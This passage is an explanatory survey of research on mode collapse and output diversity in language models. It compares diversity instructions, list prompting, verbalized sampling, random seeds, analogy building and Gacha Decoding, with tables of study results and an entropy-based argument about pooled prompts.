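DeepSeek reached the reference score in all ten runs with the hint and in none without it, so the model could already write such a molecule, and a few lines of text were enough to make it do so. The hint moved the search to a better principle but made it only a little more diverse, with an average of 2.2 to 2.4 effective scaffolds at the end of the runs, compared with 1.2 without the hint. The same hint slightly lowered Qwen's average regardless of when it was given, and GPT-5.4's average rose only when it had the hint from the start.

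On the residence-hall network, a hint given after 40% of the budget had been used recommended combining nodes with different roles. It lowered the average error by 53% for Qwen, 33% for DeepSeek and 27% for GPT-5.4, but not for Sonnet. How the hint helped is uncertain, because the errors varied widely between runs and none of Qwen's five saved summaries clearly reflected the recommended principle. Neither task included a comparison with a vague or irrelevant hint.

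The kernel experiments used three levels of hint, from vague to detailed. Level 1 was a general warning that searches on the problem tend to settle early on an approach far slower than the hardware allows, with an instruction to stop tuning whenever the kernels in the prompt all divided the computation the same way and to propose something fundamentally different. Level 2 named the expert's principle, such as splitting the sequence into chunks. Level 3 added an outline of how to implement it, but no code. The model received each hint either from the start of the run or once its recent kernels had converged on one approach. The gain is the best time without the hint divided by the best time with it, so a value above 1 means the best kernel was faster with the hint. Differences within about 5% count as no change.

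| Timing | Hint | Runs compared | Faster | Slower | Unchanged | Average gain (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1: warning | 48 | 28 | 12 | 8 | 1.17 |
| From the start | 2: named principle | 46 | 14 | 21 | 11 | 0.83 |
| From the start | 3: principle and outline | 46 | 20 | 15 | 11 | 1.07 |
| After narrowing | 1: warning | 41 | 12 | 10 | 19 | 1.11 |
| After narrowing | 2: named principle | 41 | 13 | 9 | 19 | 1.01 |
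| After narrowing | 3: principle and outline | 41 | 16 | 8 | 17 | 0.99 |

From the start, the general warning had the largest average gain, and naming the expert's principle made kernels slower on average. Ran and colleagues found that a model given the more specific hints could adopt the expert's approach and still not write a fast kernel. That weakens the idea that kernel searches stall only because the right principle never comes up, since the model must also be able to implement what the hint describes. The warning may have worked better because it let each model choose an alternative it could implement, but nobody has tested this explanation.

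The warning's advantage is uncertain. With the warning, 28 of the 48 runs ended with faster kernels and 12 with slower ones. Some of these differences would have occurred anyway, because two runs of the same search rarely end with equally fast kernels. If the warning had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time, but this is the most favourable of six comparisons. After narrowing, when a warning should be most useful, nearly as many runs got slower as got faster. The 17% gain is also small, given that the searches' kernels often took more than 20 times as long as the expert's.

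The warning also implied that a much faster kernel was possible. Ran and colleagues knew this because they had the expert's kernel, but an engineer with a new problem wouldn't know it.

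## Telling the model to be diverse

The warning Ran and colleagues gave the model when a kernel search stalled is prompt engineering, which here means changing the text a model receives while keeping its weights, the sampling settings and the surrounding program the same. It is also a diversity instruction, because it asks for a different approach without supplying one. Such instructions are very easy to try, but there is a simple argument that they can't work.

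### The argument that prompting can't work

The argument goes like this:

1. A prompt doesn't change the weights. It only conditions the distribution the model has learned, which means that it determines which of the learned probabilities apply.
2. Post-training has collapsed that distribution onto a few answers.
3. So whatever the prompt, the model's answers will collapse around those same few.

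The first premise is true, though a prompt can also contain information the model never learned, such as a description of a new algorithm. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise. Researchers measure collapse by giving a model one prompt many times, which shows that its answers to the same prompt vary little. Even if a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, changing the prompt can change the answer.

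A standard identity for entropy makes this precise. Suppose an engineer uses m prompts equally often. Write X for the prompt, Y for the kind of answer, H for entropy and I(X; Y) for the mutual information, which measures how much the kind of answer depends on the prompt. Then

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

Taking exponentials turns this into a statement about effective numbers:

effective number in the whole pool = exp(H(Y | X)) × exp(I(X; Y))

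The factor exp(H(Y | X)) is the effective number of kinds that a single prompt produces, averaged over the prompts. Mode collapse pushes it towards 1. The factor exp(I(X; Y)) ranges from 1, when every prompt produces the same mix of answers, to m, when no two prompts share an answer. If 20 prompts each name a different memory layout and the model writes a single, different kind of kernel for each, the pool has 20 effective kinds even though the model has collapsed completely on every prompt. The impossibility argument relies on the unsupported assumption that exp(I(X; Y)) is always 1.

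For a fixed instruction, however, that assumption is correct. Adding "be original" to every prompt in a search only replaces one fixed text with another, so any gain has to come from a wider spread of answers to the new text. The instruction also doesn't specify a direction to search in. The model has learned what usually follows a request for originality, and that may be just as narrow as what follows an ordinary request. Even when repeatedly asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 nearly always answered Valparaíso.

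### Forbidding the usual answer

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) shows the difference between a vague instruction and a specific one. The researchers had 20 models write stories in four languages and calculated the chance that two characters from the same model's stories shared a name. With the ordinary prompt, this chance averaged 7.3%, excluding one model that rarely named its characters.

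Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models and by 1.1 percentage points on average, though a change that small could be random variation.

In another test, the researchers gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The average chance that two characters shared a name fell to about 1.6%, roughly equivalent to going from an even choice among 14 names to an even choice among 61. Mozo Quesada and colleagues emphasise that the models then began repeating other names. One version of Gemma called 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had seldom named characters before, used Zorvath 78 times. But most models repeated names much less than before, so the ban reduced repetition overall.

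It also made the names less realistic. The share that appeared in official registers of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A kernel search that forbade the usual designs might similarly produce more variety but fewer kernels that work. The engineer would also need to know which designs are usual. The researchers identified the usual names by counting names in each model's earlier stories.

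### Five ways to ask for a better metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues tested diversity instructions on the kind of request that made the Hivemind study famous. Their plain prompt was "Write a metaphor about" followed by one of twelve topics. They compared it with five rewordings, which they chose before seeing any results:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
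- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling the model to consider what most language models would write, then choose a different approach

Each of 15 models answered every wording 50 times per topic. All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied on average, both within single models and in the combined pool. The poet prompt had the largest effect, lowering the mean similarity of the pool from about 0.66 to 0.56. Its answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so extra length can't explain the gain. By the same measure, though, the models' average answers were no further apart than before.

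The poet prompt produced a larger increase in the effective rank, which is calculated almost the same way as the Vendi Score but after subtracting the average embedding. For the pool, it rose from 44 to 120. But the effective rank counts every direction in which answers differ, even if the differences are slight. With the plain prompt, time has the second-highest effective rank of the twelve topics within single models, even though most of the answers on that topic are about rivers. The increase is therefore weak evidence of new ideas.

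Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas directly by having Claude Fable 5 label 100 answers per topic for the plain prompt and two of the rewordings. They repeated this with a second sample.

| | Plain prompt | Poet | Avoid what most models write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest idea, share of classified answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Commonest idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

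The commonest idea clearly lost ground. The rise in the effective number of ideas, from 3.34 to about 4, was not statistically significant.

However, the method could have missed many new ideas. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it, so nine answers with the same new idea would have gone unclassified. The share of unclassified answers rose from 20% with the plain prompt to between 39% and 45% with the rewordings. Those answers may contain dozens of rare ideas, or they may be odd variations that were hard to label. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

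For a search, an effect of this size would be useful but small. When the most common idea falls from 48% to 34%, the share left for all other ideas grows by a factor of about 1.27. If a rare family of kernels gained in proportion, its probability per draw would rise from 0.001 to 0.00127, and its chance of appearing in 200 draws would rise from 18% to 22%. Wording can have a much larger effect, as when a request for "exploratory modifications" made a model keep restructuring small programs, or no effect, as when Redko and colleagues told models to optimise like Bayesian optimisation.

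### Original answers are not always varied answers

Some studies find much stronger effects of prompting, but they score how original the answers are instead of counting the distinct answers. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. They used an automated scorer to rate each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and measured how much each source of variation contributed to the differences in scores.

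| Source of variation | Average originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated samples of the same prompt and model | 11% | 34% |

Most of the remaining variation comes from combinations of prompt and model, since some prompts suited some models better than others.

The 36% is weaker support for prompting than it looks, because it measures how much of the variation in scores the prompt explains, not how varied the ideas are. If a new prompt made every model propose the same highly original use for a bottle, the scores would rise and the prompt would explain a large part of the variation, but the ideas would be less diverse than before. The 11% for repeated samples also understates how much single ideas vary. Each answer listed about 48 ideas on average, and its score was the mean of their scores, which smooths out most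 of the differences between ideas.

These percentages also depend on the choice of prompts. Three of the ten clearly raised originality: one told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, one told it to think across domains such as art and survival, and one told it to avoid generic ideas. Adding an example, asking the model to think step by step, and making four minor changes to the wording had little effect. If more of the ten prompts had been ineffective, prompting would have had a smaller share. The low figure for the number of ideas is unsurprising, because none of the prompts asked for more ideas.

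One of the minor changes unintentionally reduced variety. Haase and colleagues told the models not to use the titles or colons that many of them normally put before each idea. The models complied, but their phrasing became more alike, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points. An engineer who tightens the output format of a search could narrow the proposals in the same way without noticing.

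*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) likewise reports that asking for creativity raised every model's creativity score on open-ended tasks. On tasks with constrained solutions, most models' scores also rose, but the score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, fell.

### Showing the model its earlier answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compares a diversity instruction with other prompts by counting the different answers each produces. The benchmark contains 1,100 requests that should get varied answers, such as naming a Fields Medal winner or recommending a car. A trained classifier decides whether two answers differ enough that someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy against human labels as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

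Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all now old models, each answered 100 of these requests eight times. Eight people also answered the same requests. Describing the model as "a producer of unique answers" in an instruction increased the number of different answers only slightly, as did paraphrasing the request each time. Keeping all the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one raised the variety of all three models to roughly that of the eight people.

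The formula for the pool helps explain these results. The instruction was the same on every draw, and the paraphrases differed in ways that didn't change the answer. A growing list of earlier answers gives the model a new prompt each time and, unlike "be original", specifies what to avoid. However, the people were the paper's authors, who all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have set a higher standard.

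Avoiding a car that someone has already recommended is much easier than inventing a different kind of plot. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tried the same approach with short stories. Models took turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each model saw every earlier story from its group and was told to be as different as possible. One group consisted of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. A small model trained for the purpose then judged which of two stories was more similar to a third.

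Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but there was little overall gain, and the judge still usually found a model's story closer to another model's than to a person's. This test could miss some real improvement because it only compares similarities, so the judge's choices might hardly change if the models' stories all moved further apart but stayed closer to each other than to human stories. Even so, the result is a warning for searches that need new principles, because a model can avoid the details of everything in its prompt and still follow the same plan.

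### A different prompt for every draw

The clearest evidence against the impossibility argument comes from *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which changed only the answering model's prompts. The experiment trained one copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to write primers, short pieces of advice for a particular request. A second copy, with its weights unchanged, received the request with a primer and wrote the answer. For a request to describe a time traveller's first impression, one primer suggested an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answer described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal inside it.

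The training rewarded primers that led to good, varied answers. A second version also rewarded answers unlike the model's usual ones. The table shows results on 100 NoveltyBench requests, with 64 answers to each and a new primer for every answer. It also includes DGRPO and DARLING, two methods that train the answering model itself. Where there are two figures, the second is for the version with the extra reward.

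| Method | Different kinds among 64 answers | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 18.1 | 90.5 |
| Primers from an untrained model | 20.0 | 91.7 |
| Primers from a trained model | 39.5 / 45.3 | 88.2 / 85.7 |
| Answering model trained with DGRPO | 37.1 / 33.4 | 87.5 / 77.3 |
| Answering model trained with DARLING | 20.5 / 28.1 | 93.6 / 88.4 |

The trained primers more than doubled the number of different answers and only slightly reduced their quality, which shows that a prompt can lead a model beyond the same few answers. The primers also worked with four commercial models that weren't used in the training, increasing the number of different answers by a factor of 4.5 to 10.

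The untrained primers also gave the answering model a new text on every draw, but they added only about two kinds of answer. Prompts therefore have to differ in ways that change the answer, and Qwen3-8B didn't write such prompts well until it was trained. An engineer who asks a model to invent its own varied instructions may find the same lack of variety in the instructions. The experiment tested only open-ended writing, not programs or other candidates that a computer can check.

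### Whether the remedy must lie in training

These results bear on the dispute over the min-p test in the Hivemind study. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from that test that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" so that users wouldn't have to intervene. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure can't show this. They also point out that the sentence could mean either that nothing done after training can reduce mode collapse or that a good remedy should work without effort from the user.

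Trained primers and lists of earlier answers both increased variety without changing the answering model's weights, so the stronger claim that nothing done after training can help now looks false.

The claim about defaults is more reasonable. Someone who types a single request into a chatbot gets the most typical answer and has no reason to suspect that others exist. NoveltyBench similarly argues that prompting workarounds are cumbersome and leave the underlying distribution as narrow as before. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider could add the better wording for the user. That is true, but a fixed instruction of this kind did little on NoveltyBench. The objection about effort hardly matters in a search loop, because an engineer writes the prompts anyway and software can change them on every turn.

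Experiments with DGRPO and with the stored solutions of d'Aliberti and colleagues provide evidence that changes in training can help too, but they don't show that training is the only remedy. It may be the only one for designs that a model can't write correctly under any prompt, though neither side in the dispute has tested that case.

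## Asking for sets, and putting outside material in the prompt

Besides telling the model to be original, a prompt can ask for several answers at once. This helps because the earlier answers are in the model's context as it generates the next one, so it can avoid repeating them. A program can also add something random to each prompt, such as a word or a persona, so that each call starts from different text. Both methods can add a lot of variety, but the extra answers aren't always good.

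### Four ways to ask for thirty jokes

Suppose someone wants 30 jokes about coffee from a model that has collapsed completely and always gives its most likely response to a prompt. Thirty separate requests for a joke produce the same joke 30 times. A request for five jokes produces five different ones, because a list that repeats one joke five times is unlikely. But six requests for five jokes produce the same list six times, so the person still has only five jokes. Asking for another joke 30 times in one conversation shows the model all its earlier jokes, but later jokes may be small variations on them.

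The fourth way is verbalized sampling, which asks for five jokes with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that a request for one joke typically gets the most stereotypical joke, a request for a list gets a set of related jokes with equal weight, and a request for jokes with probabilities gets an approximation of the whole range that the base model learned. If typicality bias has sharpened the model's choice of a single joke, describing the range could avoid that sharpening. Users can also ask only for answers below a probability threshold, and lower thresholds made Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers more varied. However, the stated probabilities are generated text and needn't match how often the model would give each answer.

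The paper tested these prompts on ten models, using 100 requests each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per request. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers as a percentage.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Successive turns | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

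Verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one at a time. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, achieved 59% to 89% of that gain, depending on the task, so the probabilities added only the remaining 11% to 41%.

Adding probabilities made more difference when people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For stories, the average rating was 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, asking for a list raised the rating from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01. Each task had only 90 rated pairs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

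Verbalized sampling also recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, according to the paper. This figure measures only variety, and some of a base model's variety comes from poor answers, so the share of lost good ideas recovered may differ. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality scores by about four points with smaller models and three with larger ones, on a scale where poems scored in the 60s. Asking the model to think step by step first avoided most of this loss.

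One experiment tested whether the extra variety was useful. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompt, another model solved them, and the researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the solved problems. Before training, Qwen averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests. It scored 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time, 30.5% with lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the problems, lists and verbalized sampling gave almost the same result, 28.2% and 28.6%.

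Prompting for a set can also add to the effect of changing the weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that puts some of the base model's layers back into a post-trained model. On open-ended questions, combining this method with verbalized sampling produced more correct answers than the prompt alone.

### Plain lists do about as well

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because a plain request for every possible answer did about as well or better. Their measure, diversity coverage, combines variety and quality by dividing the total quality score of all the different answers by the highest possible total for that number of answers.

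The table shows the coverage of 200 answers per question on open-ended questions from NoveltyBench. In one format, the request for a full list came right after the question. In the other, it was in a standing instruction that applied to every question, as in the original verbalized sampling prompt.

| Where the prompt asks for a list | Asks for probabilities | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
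| After the question | No | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| After the question | Yes | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| In a standing instruction | No | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| In a standing instruction | Yes | 17.5% | 25.5% |

Asking for probabilities lowered coverage in the first format and raised it by at most one percentage point in the second. For GPT-4o, the position of the request mattered more than the probabilities. Both models are old, and these prompts asked for as many answers as possible instead of five at a time, so the results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, but they suggest that asking for a list is the more dependable part of the method.

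Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Plain lists often produced more variety than verbalized sampling, personas or random strings, even though the comparison excluded low-quality answers. Geng and colleagues tuned the number of answers per list and drew up to 512 answers per request, compared with about 8 to 32 in earlier studies. They suggest that these two differences explain why earlier work rated lists lower.

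Asking for a list lowers the quality of the answers, an effect Liu and colleagues measured separately. They took a set of real chatbot requests and, for each one, picked one of 18 open models at random and collected 50 answers.

| Prompt | Different answers among 50 | Average quality out of 10 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
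| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Quality fell and became more uneven further down the list. In a similar test, answers in full lists were about a third as long as answers given one at a time. A search with a fast, reliable scorer can tolerate lower average quality because it keeps only the best candidates, but the loss matters more if each evaluation takes hours.

Lists are also harder to use for long answers, since a model can list 50 product names in one response but not 50 complete kernels. Geng and colleagues found that lists worked well for short chat answers and much less well for stories. An engineer can instead ask for a list of short design descriptions and have the model implement each one in a separate call. PlanSearch similarly separates ideas from code.

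### How much a seed can add

A seed, in this setting, is something that a program picks at random and puts in the prompt. If X is now the seed and Y is still the kind of answer, the entropy identity for pooled prompts, H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y), sets a limit on how much seeds can add. The mutual information I(X; Y) also equals H(X) − H(X | Y). The last term is the uncertainty about the seed that remains once someone has seen the answer. It can't be negative, so I(X; Y) is at most H(X), and

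H(Y) ≤ H(Y | X) + H(X)

Suppose a program chooses among 64 seeds with equal probability, so that H(X) = ln 64. If the model gives only one kind of answer to each prompt, H(Y | X) is zero and the effective number of kinds is at most exp(ln 64) = 64. Running each seed a thousand times wouldn't raise that limit. If each prompt instead produces a list of ten equally common kinds, the limit rises to 640.

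The pool reaches 64 kinds only if every seed leads to a different kind, and it contains a single kind if the seed has no effect on the output. Many cases fall in between. For example, if only the first character of the seed affects the output, and the 64 seeds start with just four different characters, the pool contains at most four kinds.

The limit applies only to variety. A model that wrote a different broken kernel for every seed would reach it without producing anything useful.

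### Random strings

Random characters can add a lot of entropy to a prompt without suggesting an answer. Farmer (2026), in *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, had gpt-oss-120b write 1,000 recipes at a temperature of zero, with a different random code in each prompt. The recipes were very alike despite the different prompts. Farmer measured their spread with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one direction of the embeddings. If all the variation is split equally among ten directions, the ratio is ten. In samples of 168 recipes, the ratio was 4.4 for the model's recipes and 53.7 for recipes that people had written.

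*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tells the model to write its own random string and then use it to make a choice. Models often do this by adding up the characters' numeric codes, dividing by the number of options and taking the remainder. For example, suppose rock is 0, paper is 1 and scissors is 2, and the model writes "k7Qz". The codes add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three, so the model picks scissors. If the last letter were "y", the remainder would be 1 and the model would pick paper.

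Adding up the codes also reduces bias in the individual characters. Suppose there are M options and that dᵢ measures how far the i-th character's remainder is from an even distribution, as half the sum of the differences in probability. If the characters are independent and M is prime, the total after n characters is within

½√(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

of an even distribution. With three options, ten characters and a d of 0.25 for each, this comes to about 0.0007. A d of 0.25 is a strong bias, such as one remainder having a probability of 58% and the other two 21% each. Characters that a model writes aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for dependent characters with a different way of combining them.

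Unlike with an external seed, the prompt stays the same, so H(X) is zero. The model samples the string itself, so the method raises H(Y | X) by moving the random choice to the string, where no option is much more probable than the others.

Misaki and Akiba tested it with DeepSeek-R1 on 100 NoveltyBench requests, with eight answers to each. The strings raised the average number of different answers to 6.2, from 4.7 with an ordinary request for diversity. Paraphrasing the request gave 5.6, as did raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1. On NoveltyBench's utility score, which combines variety and quality, the higher temperature scored 6.0 and the strings 5.9. Since the strings produced more variety, their answers were probably a little worse on average.

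The method needs a model that can do the arithmetic. Models with fewer than about eight billion weights may fail at it, and even a capable model can take a shortcut, such as using only the string's first character. Geng and colleagues tested random strings by having their software supply one and tell the model to write an answer informed by it. This added much less variety than lists or personas, perhaps because a string like "aYn67" is harder to turn into a story than into a choice from a numbered list.

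### Words and concepts

A model can make more use of a seed that has a meaning. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Luo, King and colleagues, presents Recoding-Decoding, a method for people who want to explore many options, such as book topics or wedding dresses. Software adds a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" before the request, with a noun drawn from the 2,000 most common in English. It also starts each sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word, and the model has to continue from there. When the request is for a world history topic, "FOOD" and "Pas" can lead to pasta and the Silk Road, and "SKY" and "Tib" to Tibetan sky burials.

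Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list five interesting battlefields in world history, and repeated the request 1,000 times. With ordinary prompting, the model named 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. With Recoding-Decoding, it named 1,307, including many in Asia and Africa. For another request, a clustering method sorted 250 ideas from ordinary prompting into 35 groups, and 250 from Recoding-Decoding into 244.

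Nearly all the battlefields fitted the request, with a relevance score of 0.98 compared with 1.00 for ordinary prompting. Relevance is an easy standard to meet, though, and an obscure battlefield can be relevant without being interesting. Luo and colleagues deliberately let users judge usefulness, because people exploring a topic want different things from it.

The forced letters can cause spelling errors, so a second call corrects the grammar, which doubles the number of tokens. Luo and colleagues warn that if this step also corrects facts, it can easily turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. Code would need a different version, because three random letters at the start of a line would break most programs. A search could apply the method to descriptions of designs and write the code afterwards.

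To use broader seeds, Farmer had the model list 100 concepts for a recipe book in one call, then write ten recipes for each concept. In another version, the model wrote one recipe at a time, with the titles of all the earlier ones in the prompt. The table compares these methods with the random codes. Semantic coverage uses embeddings to estimate how much of the range of recipes each method reached.

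| Source of recipes | Semantic coverage | Participation ratio | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 13.1% | 4.4 | 0.34 |
| Earlier titles | 35.1% | 25.9 | 0.44 |
| Concepts | 47.0% | 48.9 | 0.56 |
| People | – | 53.7 | 0.67 |

Because the temperature was zero, the variety had to come almost entirely from the prompts. The concepts produced more of it than the list of titles did, probably because they gave the model themes to follow rather than only recipes to avoid. But the concept prompts also asked for ten recipes at once, so part of the gain may come from the list format. Farmer didn't measure whether the recipes were any good, and the model generated the concepts, so the recipes could only follow themes it had listed.

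*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested a smaller version of the same idea on stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects. One model call generated five broad directions, and the software divided 150 answers evenly among them. Five directions can multiply the effective number of kinds per prompt by at most five, because of the entropy limit, but they gave the best balance of diversity, automatic quality scores and token use when the prompt also asked for an answer that would stand out from others. Showing the model earlier answers and asking for different ones could produce similarly varied pools, but it used many more tokens because the model had to write a first pool and then a second.

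### Analogies

A prompt that asks for ideas from another field, without supplying any, leaves the choice of field to the model. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, show that this choice can collapse too. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ways to solve 50 research problems, using three methods. The first asked only for a solution, the second had the model name other fields and then look for a solution there, and the third had it build an analogy first.

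To build the analogy, the model lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then finds a problem in another field with similar relations. For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug into tissue resembles an underground tank that leaks a chemical into soil. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads and gradually washes away. In a second call, the model uses the analogy to search for a solution. In this example, it found software that hydrologists use to predict how pollution moves through groundwater.

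The table gives average Vendi Scores for 150 answers per problem. The figures for analogies are calculated from the percentage gains that Shen and colleagues report.

| Method | Variety of fields | Variety of solutions | Solutions that a model judged novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a solution | 2.64 | 5.81 | 2–9% |
| Ask for one from another field | 2.84 | 8.34 | 22–38% |
| Build an analogy first | about 5.7 | about 15.9 | 50–69% |

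When asked for solutions from other fields, the models kept using the same seven or eight fields. Having them build an analogy roughly doubled the variety. Both methods used two calls per answer, so the gain didn't come from extra calls. The analogy depends on the details of the problem, which may be why it leads to less obvious fields than a general request does.

People compared solutions from the two cross-field methods and found the analogy-based one more novel 78% of the time. They judged the analogy-based solutions to be reasonable approaches 67% of the time. Shen and colleagues also implemented analogy-based solutions to four biomedical problems. One improved some measures of predicted cell responses nearly 13-fold, and another set new records on two datasets about short strands of DNA or RNA. These results show that unusual ideas from a prompt can work very well, but we can't infer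 from four chosen cases how many of the other ideas would.

### Letting a program choose

Models that can list many options are often bad at choosing among them at random. Gacha Decoding therefore has the model write the options and a random number generator pick one. To write a story, the model first identifies the choices that will shape it, such as the setting, the main character and the narrator. It then lists possible settings, and the software picks one at random, with each equally likely. The model then lists characters that fit that setting, the software picks again, and this repeats for the remaining choices. Finally, the model writes a story based on all the choices.

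Six choices with five options each give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible plans. Each choice also changes the later lists, so setting a story in ancient Rome can lead to plot options about gladiators that a general list would not include.

Geng and colleagues compared Gacha Decoding with other prompts on chat requests, stories and descriptions for an image generator. They counted only answers whose quality was above 95% of the average for ordinary answers to the same request. On chat requests with Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers from Gacha Decoding were as varied as 256 from plain lists. It took about 23 to match 256 answers from personas, about 12 to match 256 from verbalized sampling and about 7 to match 256 from random strings. These figures don't include the extra tokens Gacha Decoding uses to plan each answer, and they are based on Vendi Scores of embeddings, which don't count ideas directly.

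The next table shows what happened when Geng and colleagues removed parts of the method. It gives Vendi Scores for 128 answers from Opus 4.8, after the quality filter.

| Version | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.6 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Model picks from its own options | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Model makes each choice without listing options | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Model lists complete plans | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
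| Each choice ignores the earlier ones | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

Variety on chat requests halved when the model picked from its own list of options, because it kept choosing from the middle. Gacha Decoding also stayed diverse when three open models always chose their most likely token. H(Y | X) was then zero, so all the variety came from the random number generator. List prompts lost much of their variety under the same conditions.

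A small trial in protein design comes closer to an engineering search. For each of eight targets, GPT-5.5 described proteins that should bind to it, and another model turned the descriptions into structures. Among the designs that passed a computer check of predicted binding quality, those from Gacha Decoding had the most varied structures. For PD-1, a target in cancer treatment, lists and verbalized sampling produced only proteins made of helices, while Gacha Decoding also found designs that combined helices with flat sheets. Laboratory tests would have to show whether the designs bind.

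### Product ideas

Product ideas let researchers compare prompts with people, and measure variety and usefulness on the same task. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from GPT-4 and from students for products that college students could buy for under $50. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The model's ideas had higher average ratings and were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. Having an AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style made no meaningful difference to their ratings, so the model's advantage didn't come from more persuasive writing.

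The model's ideas were also less varied and slightly less novel. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that a company developing a product cares about the quality of its best idea, which depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. A narrow set with a high average can therefore contain a better top idea than a varied set with a low average. Variety matters more when a company wants to pursue several different ideas, or when the best idea is of a kind the model rarely generates.

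People usually produce more varied ideas when they work separately, but separate sessions with one model don't have the same effect. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) explains that each person has only a small part of human knowledge, so a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows bird migrations while a software engineer suggests a game. Every new session with a model starts from the same combined knowledge and the same probabilities, so a hundred sessions about fitness products tend to return to the same needs and kinds of device.

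Ideas also converge within a session. If the first idea is a smart device that tracks progress, many of the next ones may also combine sensors and tracking. People do this too, and psychologists call it fixation.

Deng and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem, using GPT-4o and human participants who each wrote ten ideas for fitness products. Giving every session a different ordinary persona, such as a student who loves Zumba, made ideas differ more between sessions. But it made ideas within each session more alike, because the persona stayed in the prompt throughout. In the entropy formula, personas raised I(X; Y) but lowered H(Y | X). The second remedy reduced fixation by having the model write ten short titles, revise them to be more different from each other, and only then expand them into full ideas. With both remedies, the model produced more varied ideas than people did, and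 the results also held for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Deng and colleagues compared the ideas by sorting them into categories along three dimensions of a product. This avoids a common problem with embeddings, which can make people's ideas look more diverse than they are. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71.

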